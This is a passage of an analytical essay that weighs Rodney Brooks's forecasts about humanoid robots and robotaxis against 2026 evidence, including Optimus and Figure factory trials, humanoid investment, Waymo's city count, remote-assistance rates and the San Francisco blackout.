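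But a business may not need 99.9%. At 99%, one person could look after 17 robots, which might well be profitable if a failure means a dropped bracket. If a failure puts the wrong part on a car and stops the line, even 99.9% could be too low. The rule sets one threshold for every job, so it is a rough guide to when robots will be profitable in a particular job.

The evidence for the ten-year figure is mostly Brooks's own experience. *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* presents the laws as lessons from almost five decades of work. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* adds historical examples. Brooks heard a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich, but people didn't start to think such cars were practical until a 2007 race. Software is slow too. Bell Labs began Unix in 1969, and its free descendant Linux, begun in 1991, didn't win over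 Microsoft until 2012. These are good illustrations, but Brooks chose them and hasn't counted how many robot technologies took more or less than ten years.

When a reader suggested that the cycles are getting shorter, Brooks accused him of making the "this time is different" mistake. Brooks's own Scorecard contains a partial exception, the Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later. Brooks admits he didn't foresee that growth of 38% a year. But the rocket had been flying for eight years when that growth began, so it fits the ten-year rule fairly well.

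A better reason to think robots could now improve faster is that companies with large fleets could find problems much sooner than Rethink could in the 2010s. Rare failures are hard to fix because engineers seldom see them. One robot that makes 2,880 picks a shift and succeeds on 99.99% of them fails about twice a week, but a thousand such robots would fail 288 times a day. A fleet helps less with wear, because testing whether a hand lasts three years takes about three years unless engineers can speed up the ageing.

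Brooks also hasn't said which demonstration starts the ten years, so the rule can give quite different dates for the same robot. If the period began with Apollo 2's work at Mercedes-Benz, the rule gives late 2036. But a computer-controlled arm at MIT was stacking blocks in 1961, and Brooks's own robots were working in factories by 2012. He would presumably say that neither demonstrated today's target task.

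### Factory work so far

Tesla has greatly increased production of its Optimus humanoid, but it still keeps most of the robots for testing, training and collecting data. In *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, Lambert (2026) cites a report by The Information that output rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. The robots in Tesla's factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Tesla plans to sell a later version that has to meet stricter durability tests.

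In October, Musk told investors that Optimus deliveries to other companies would start around the end of 2027. According to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Musk said the hands, the AI and the robot's durability all needed work, and that Tesla had to make sure the robot didn't wear out after a month. By comparison, Brooks's Sawyer robot in Oregon ran for the equivalent of four years without a break. Tesla also plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy", which will test how much a large fleet can speed up learning.

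*Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) likewise reports that customer shipments could be ready in 2027. At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Musk said he expected Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026). He had also given 2027 in January, but for sales to the public. By October, the planned first buyers were companies with jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock.

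Figure has an outside customer in BMW. In June 2026, its Figure 03 robot took over sequencing parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, according to Boeriu (2026), in *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina*. Küstür (2026) describes the job in *BMW’nin yeni fabrika çalışanı Figure 03 robotu oldu*. Parts arrive mixed together in large containers, and the robot takes them out one at a time and puts them on a trolley in the order the assembly workers need them. An automated tugger train or transport robot then moves the trolley to the line.

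This is almost the same job as at Mercedes-Benz. It suits today's humanoids because the robot can stay in one area, pick up rigid parts and let wheeled equipment carry them. BMW began its humanoid trials about two years earlier with the previous model, Figure 02, and then gave the new model a different task. A customer that returns after a pilot is better evidence than a demonstration video, although a carmaker might also pay to learn about a technology that doesn't yet save it money.

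In a Wall Street Journal article that Brooks quotes in his January Scorecard, Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the company had been trying to figure out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work". Lambert thinks Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng are at least as far along as Tesla and face the same three problems with hands, durability and AI.

None of this work contradicts Brooks's forecast about profitability yet, but it makes the forecast more likely to fail. Sorting brackets needs only modest dexterity, so his forecast depends on the robots costing more than they save until late 2035. That is a long time for carmakers to test such a narrow job without making it profitable.

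### What investment shows

Investors have been much more confident than the factory results justify. They put about $1.4 billion into humanoid companies in 2024 and about $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*. Figure raised more than $1 billion of the 2025 total at a valuation of $39 billion, up from $2.6 billion nineteen months earlier.

State of AI had predicted that investment in humanoids would fall because companies would struggle to find products that customers wanted. It now says it confused whether humanoids will work commercially with whether investors will keep funding the attempt. A small chance of replacing much of the world's manual labour can justify a large investment, even if the robots do nothing useful for years. Some of Figure's backers also have other reasons to invest. NVIDIA, Intel and Qualcomm make chips, and Brookfield is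 Figure's partner in collecting video.

State of AI suggests looking instead at whether customers renew, how much they use the robots, how often people have to step in, and what maintenance and installation cost. Those figures would test Brooks's forecast directly.

### Homes, care and deliveries

Brooks's January 2026 Scorecard lists twelve things a person has to accept to believe the humanoid companies' chief executives. Some are judgments about hype, but others can be checked. He wrote that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work, which is hard to defend after the trials at BMW and Mercedes-Benz. He also wrote that they couldn't recharge themselves, although Figure had announced in October 2025 that Figure 03 could step onto a stand and charge through its feet.

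Brooks also said that humanoids run for minutes rather than hours and need a person to help them up after a fall. Figure's long parcel-sorting livestream doesn't settle the first point, because robots with short-lived batteries could take turns. Ordinary engineering tends to solve problems like these, so they are weak grounds for pessimism about 2035.

Brooks's point about remote operators is more serious. He wrote that every current plan for humanoids in customers' homes involved a person operating the robot remotely, and that all in-person demonstrations of robots handling objects did too. He also said that Tesla presented its humanoids as autonomous at a 2024 event while people were controlling them. A remotely operated home robot could still be useful, and the operator's work could supply training data. But the owner would be paying for someone's labour and letting a stranger see into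 the house. The large fleet 1X plans would need many operators unless the robots soon did most of the work alone.

In July 2026, Brooks reviewed three of his 2018 predictions about robots in and around homes and concluded that all three had been too optimistic. The first was about a robot that can get around almost any US home. He now says the 2030 and 2035 dates he gave for products are "in real danger" because nobody has shown such a robot even in a laboratory. He says the homes in the companies' videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. Figure's robot learned to find its way through cluttered rooms, but Brooks's test also includes steps, narrow gaps between furniture and the mess of lived-in homes.

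Elderly care combines the problems of hands, legs and weight. A robot that helps someone off a toilet has to touch the person, bear some of their weight and not fall on them. Brooks now thinks a robot that can do several such tasks is "much, much further away" than 2028. He had assumed that governments and other funders would see the shortage of carers coming and pay for the basic research, but he says they haven't. He fears that most people now aged between 40 and 65 will have no one to look after them at the end of their lives.

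Brooks's third prediction was that a robot would carry a package from a vehicle into a house no earlier than 2025 in a laboratory demonstration and no earlier than 2028 in real use. He graded the second date correct 18 months early because he hasn't seen a plausible demonstration. In 2019, a carmaker and a humanoid company made a film of a robot getting out of a van and climbing three steps to leave a package at the door, and he thinks the industry is not much closer to doing that in practice. Today's food delivery robots avoid the hardest part, since one person loads the food, the customer takes it out, and a remote operator can take over if the robot gets into trouble on the way.

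## Which robotaxi companies will survive, and how fast they will spread

Robotaxis also depend on people working out of sight, but unlike humanoids, they already carry many paying passengers. This provides much firmer evidence for judging Brooks's prediction that only Waymo and Zoox matter.

### Why Brooks counts only two companies

His main reason is capital. Brooks points out that each of the three companies that had run US taxis with no human driver on board had a very large company behind it: General Motors (GM) at Cruise, Google's parent Alphabet at Waymo, and Amazon at Zoox. A newcomer would need a lot of money to compete, even in cities the leaders haven't reached. He thinks investors would stop providing it if either leader failed or stopped growing fast.

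Cruise was once the leader and ran the first regular robotaxi service in a major downtown, San Francisco's. In 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit the person and then dragged them about 20 feet while trying to pull off the road. GM suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024. GM had spent nearly a decade and $10 billion on it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Brooks quotes. The company attributed the closure to the time and cost of expanding and to rising competition.

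Zoox is a distant second to Waymo. In January 2026 it served small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco in vehicles with no steering wheel. Rides were free, but only for people who had gone through an application process. By July it had enlarged its San Francisco service area, but Brooks wrote that it was "still not really available to the public". He estimates that Zoox is about two years behind Waymo and isn't sure it has the money to grow as quickly.

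### Tesla's year

In January 2026 Brooks called Tesla's robotaxi service a facade and said the company was "not on a path to becoming a real service". He had good grounds. Tesla had started in Austin in mid-2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of every car, and its 30 cars had at least seven accidents by October. Musk promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025, then cut the target to doubling the fleet. He also wanted the service in six more metropolitan areas by then, but Tesla reached none.

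Tesla did much better in 2026. In July its AI chief reported 380,000 unsupervised miles, meaning miles with no safety monitor in the car, with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). In August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running unsupervised (Bonk 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). The unsupervised total passed one million miles by 3 September (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

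On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 vehicles. The fleet includes the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. It carries passengers in Austin and Dallas and is due to start in Miami on 10 December. In January Brooks thought such a car was years from any realistic deployment and might never arrive, which proved wrong within a year.

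Tesla's case rests on how fast it is adding miles. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles, and Tesla took about 18 months. But Tesla didn't say whether its total includes supervised rides or testing. If every mile since early September was unsupervised, the fleet must have averaged about 700,000 miles a week, seven times its pace over the summer. The safety claim is also weak. Waymo's cars in California have about six collisions per million miles, counting even minor contact. At that rate, a fleet would have about two collisions in 380,000 miles, and quite possibly neither would be "notable".

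Brooks was right that Tesla would have trouble with regulators. Most of its robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than other states. In July he wrote that Tesla's cars all had a person inside or in a chase car right behind, and Tesla's definition of "unsupervised" wouldn't exclude a chase car.

Even so, "No one else matters" now looks like the weakest part of the prediction. The argument about capital never really applied to Tesla, which is itself a very large company. If Waymo and Zoox both closed, Tesla would probably carry on, and it already looks closer to second place than Zoox does.

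### The two-year warning

In January 2025, just after GM closed Cruise, Brooks gave Waymo until 1 January 2027 to expand fast enough, and get close enough to profit, to justify raising the money to serve every large US city. Otherwise, he thought, large-scale use of robotaxis with remote helpers would be "dead for at least a decade or two".

Waymo has expanded from three cities when Brooks wrote the warning to at least 13 now. It gave 4 million rides in 2024, or about 77,000 a week. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reported over 400,000 a week in February 2026, and Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reported more than half a million a week by November.

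It is harder to tell whether Waymo is close to making a profit. In January 2026 Brooks put its revenue at about $350 million a year, and he had earlier guessed that it had spent well over $10 billion in 15 years. Growth in its biggest market has also slowed. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year before but only 8% above the peak in April. If it was then giving about half a million rides a week nationally, its cities outside California averaged only about 13,000 each.

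Still, the practical test in the warning was whether Waymo could keep raising money, and Waymo seems to have passed. It had raised $5.6 billion for its 2025 expansion. A year after the warning, Brooks wrote that Waymo could probably raise significant capital without its parent company, since it was considering a stock market listing at a valuation of around $100 billion. Robotaxis with remote helpers have plainly survived, though nobody has shown that they are profitable.

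### Fifty cities before 2028

Brooks predicted in 2018 that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo was in five at the end of 2025 and promised five more for 2026. Brooks reasoned that it would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. In July 2026, 18 months before the deadline, he declared the prediction correct.

Brooks first relaxed his definition of a robotaxi. In 2018 he meant cars with no human help at all, but he now accepts services with remote helpers, as long as no safety driver sits in front. The looser definition makes his prediction easier to refute.

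But Waymo has already passed ten cities. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 after Waymo began opening Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas. To go from 14 cities to about 50, Waymo would need to grow 3.6-fold in 2027. It grew 2.8-fold in 2026, and the same growth again would bring it to 39. Brooks will probably be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected in July.

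The result also depends on how cities are counted. San Jose is one of the country's largest cities, yet Brooks counts it as part of the San Francisco service. In August California approved an expansion into 18 counties, including Alameda and Orange, where Oakland and Anaheim are. A strict count of the 100 biggest cities would include each of these three separately once cars ran there, so Waymo could get much closer to 50 without entering a new metropolitan area. It is certainly adding coverage within the areas it already serves. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes one week's additions in October.

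Waymo also opens cities gradually, first admitting people from a waiting list. It opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app only on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Denver will test the service in snow. In January Brooks noted that Waymo had promised nothing for cities with heavy snow.

### How often people help the cars

Brooks ties profit to the rate of human intervention. In remote assistance, a person only gives advice, and the car still steers and brakes. On one ride, Brooks's Waymo pulled in behind a parked truck surrounded by green cones and waited a long time before going around it. He guessed that somebody had told it to go around.

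In January 2025, Brooks wrote that cars reportedly got help from remote operators every one to two miles. A year later he said it was "believed to be every few miles". He gave no data for either figure. Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies for the rate in February 2026, and all seven refused to give it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that the frequency "varies".

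Waymo disclosed that it has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and only a US-based response team can move a stopped car (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

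California's data give a partial answer. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote assistance stops by Waymo cars in the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or one for every 25 rides. The figure probably leaves out most of the help the cars get, so it is weaker evidence against Brooks than it looks. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a "stoppage event" as one in which a car has stopped and can't go on without outside help. Companies report these events only if they last at least 30 seconds, or two minutes for the detailed reports. If Hubbard's figure follows that definition, it excludes questions that an agent answers in five seconds.

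Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and in February Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week. As a rough check, the table shows how long an agent could spend on each request if no agent were ever idle.

| Miles between requests | Requests a week | Agent time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000,000 | 11 seconds |
| 2 | 2,000,000 | 21 seconds |
| 5 | 800,000 | 53 seconds |
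| 206 (the California rate of stops) | 19,400 | 36 minutes |

Robotaxis could get help every one to two miles only if nearly every request needed just a quick yes or no. But Waymo is unlikely to pay for 36 minutes of attention per request, even with some slack for busy times. The true rate is probably between these extremes, and Brooks's "every few miles" could be right.

This matters less for profit than he suggests. Those 11,760 hours cover 400,000 rides, so each ride uses less than two minutes of an agent's time, while a taxi driver is needed for the whole trip. Other costs look larger. Waymo's cars in California had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open, which is more than the roughly $17 it earns per ride, based on Brooks's revenue figure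 and the February ride count. If "human intervention" includes these workers and the people who clean the cars and plug them in, Brooks's measure makes more sense.

Another possible reply to Brooks cites California's count of disengagements, which leaves out the times a car asks for advice and goes on driving itself. A disengagement happens when a car in testing hands control to the person in the driver's seat or that person takes it. Zoox had about one every 1,700 miles in 2019, according to Claims Journal (2020), but a car with that rate could still ask for help every few miles. Disengagement rates are also hard to compare, because a company can improve its own by testing on easier roads.

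### When the requests outran the staff

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it's safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's filing to the state's utilities commission (Waymo, 2026), the cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the requests rose well above normal, agents fell behind, and some cars sat at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

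Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo gave these numbers only on 30 January. Three weeks earlier, its representative had declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

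Seventy agents can look after 3,000 cars because the cars normally need help at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds of them request the same help at once. Hiring enough agents for the worst evening of the year would be expensive, so Waymo chose to reduce the requests instead. It can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there contact agents less often, and a sudden rise in requests sets off an alert.

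Brooks sees the confirmation step as a debugging feature that Waymo should have outgrown before deploying at scale. The blackout fix doesn't address his question about what would happen in an earthquake, when the phone network might fail and the helpers would have their own safety to think about.

### Safety and the freeway ban

In January 2025 Brooks wrote that the data so far did not support the promise that self-driving cars would be safer than human drivers, and he cited a Washington Post report that the industry's 70 million miles were too few for broad conclusions. The evidence is much better now. Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to its own analysis, reported by Fortune. That analysis deserves some caution because the result depends on which human drivers Waymo picked for comparison.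 But the gap is large, and Waymo's collision rate in California has fallen to the lowest of the seven quarters that the state has published in this form.

Regulators can still restrict Waymo despite its good average. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and resumed at the end of July. On 11 November California barred it from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused freeway rides across the country.

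The earlier pause suggests that Waymo can withstand this. Its California rides in July and August averaged about 9% below June, then reached a record in September. Losing access to city streets, as Cruise did after one terrible crash, would be far more serious.

### The prediction he didn't mark as a miss

In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He conceded that by the end of 2024, eight years early, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He graded his prediction "hemming and hawing" rather than a miss. The obvious criticism is that he was wrong and invented a grade to avoid admitting it.

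Brooks replies that in 2018 everyone was promising cars that would drive themselves, and he was predicting when that would happen. Three groups of people support the robotaxis that arrived: agents whom passengers can call, agents who advise the cars, and gig workers who fix problems on the street. He contrasts this with his own company's warehouse robots, which have no remote operators. He also says that Waymo passengers can't really choose any pickup or drop-off point, since the car chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house.

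His point about the stops is stronger than his argument about remote helpers. The prediction included the word "arbitrary", and an Uber driver will usually stop at the door. It also included the word "driverless", but a car that does all the steering and braking has no driver in the ordinary sense, even if it gets remote advice, as human taxi drivers do from dispatchers.

His treatment of the 50-city prediction makes this defence harder to accept. He agreed to count services with remote helpers for that prediction because "the world has changed out from under me", and he was still right. If he also counted them for the 2032 prediction, the half-block walk from the drop-off point would be the only reason he wasn't wrong.
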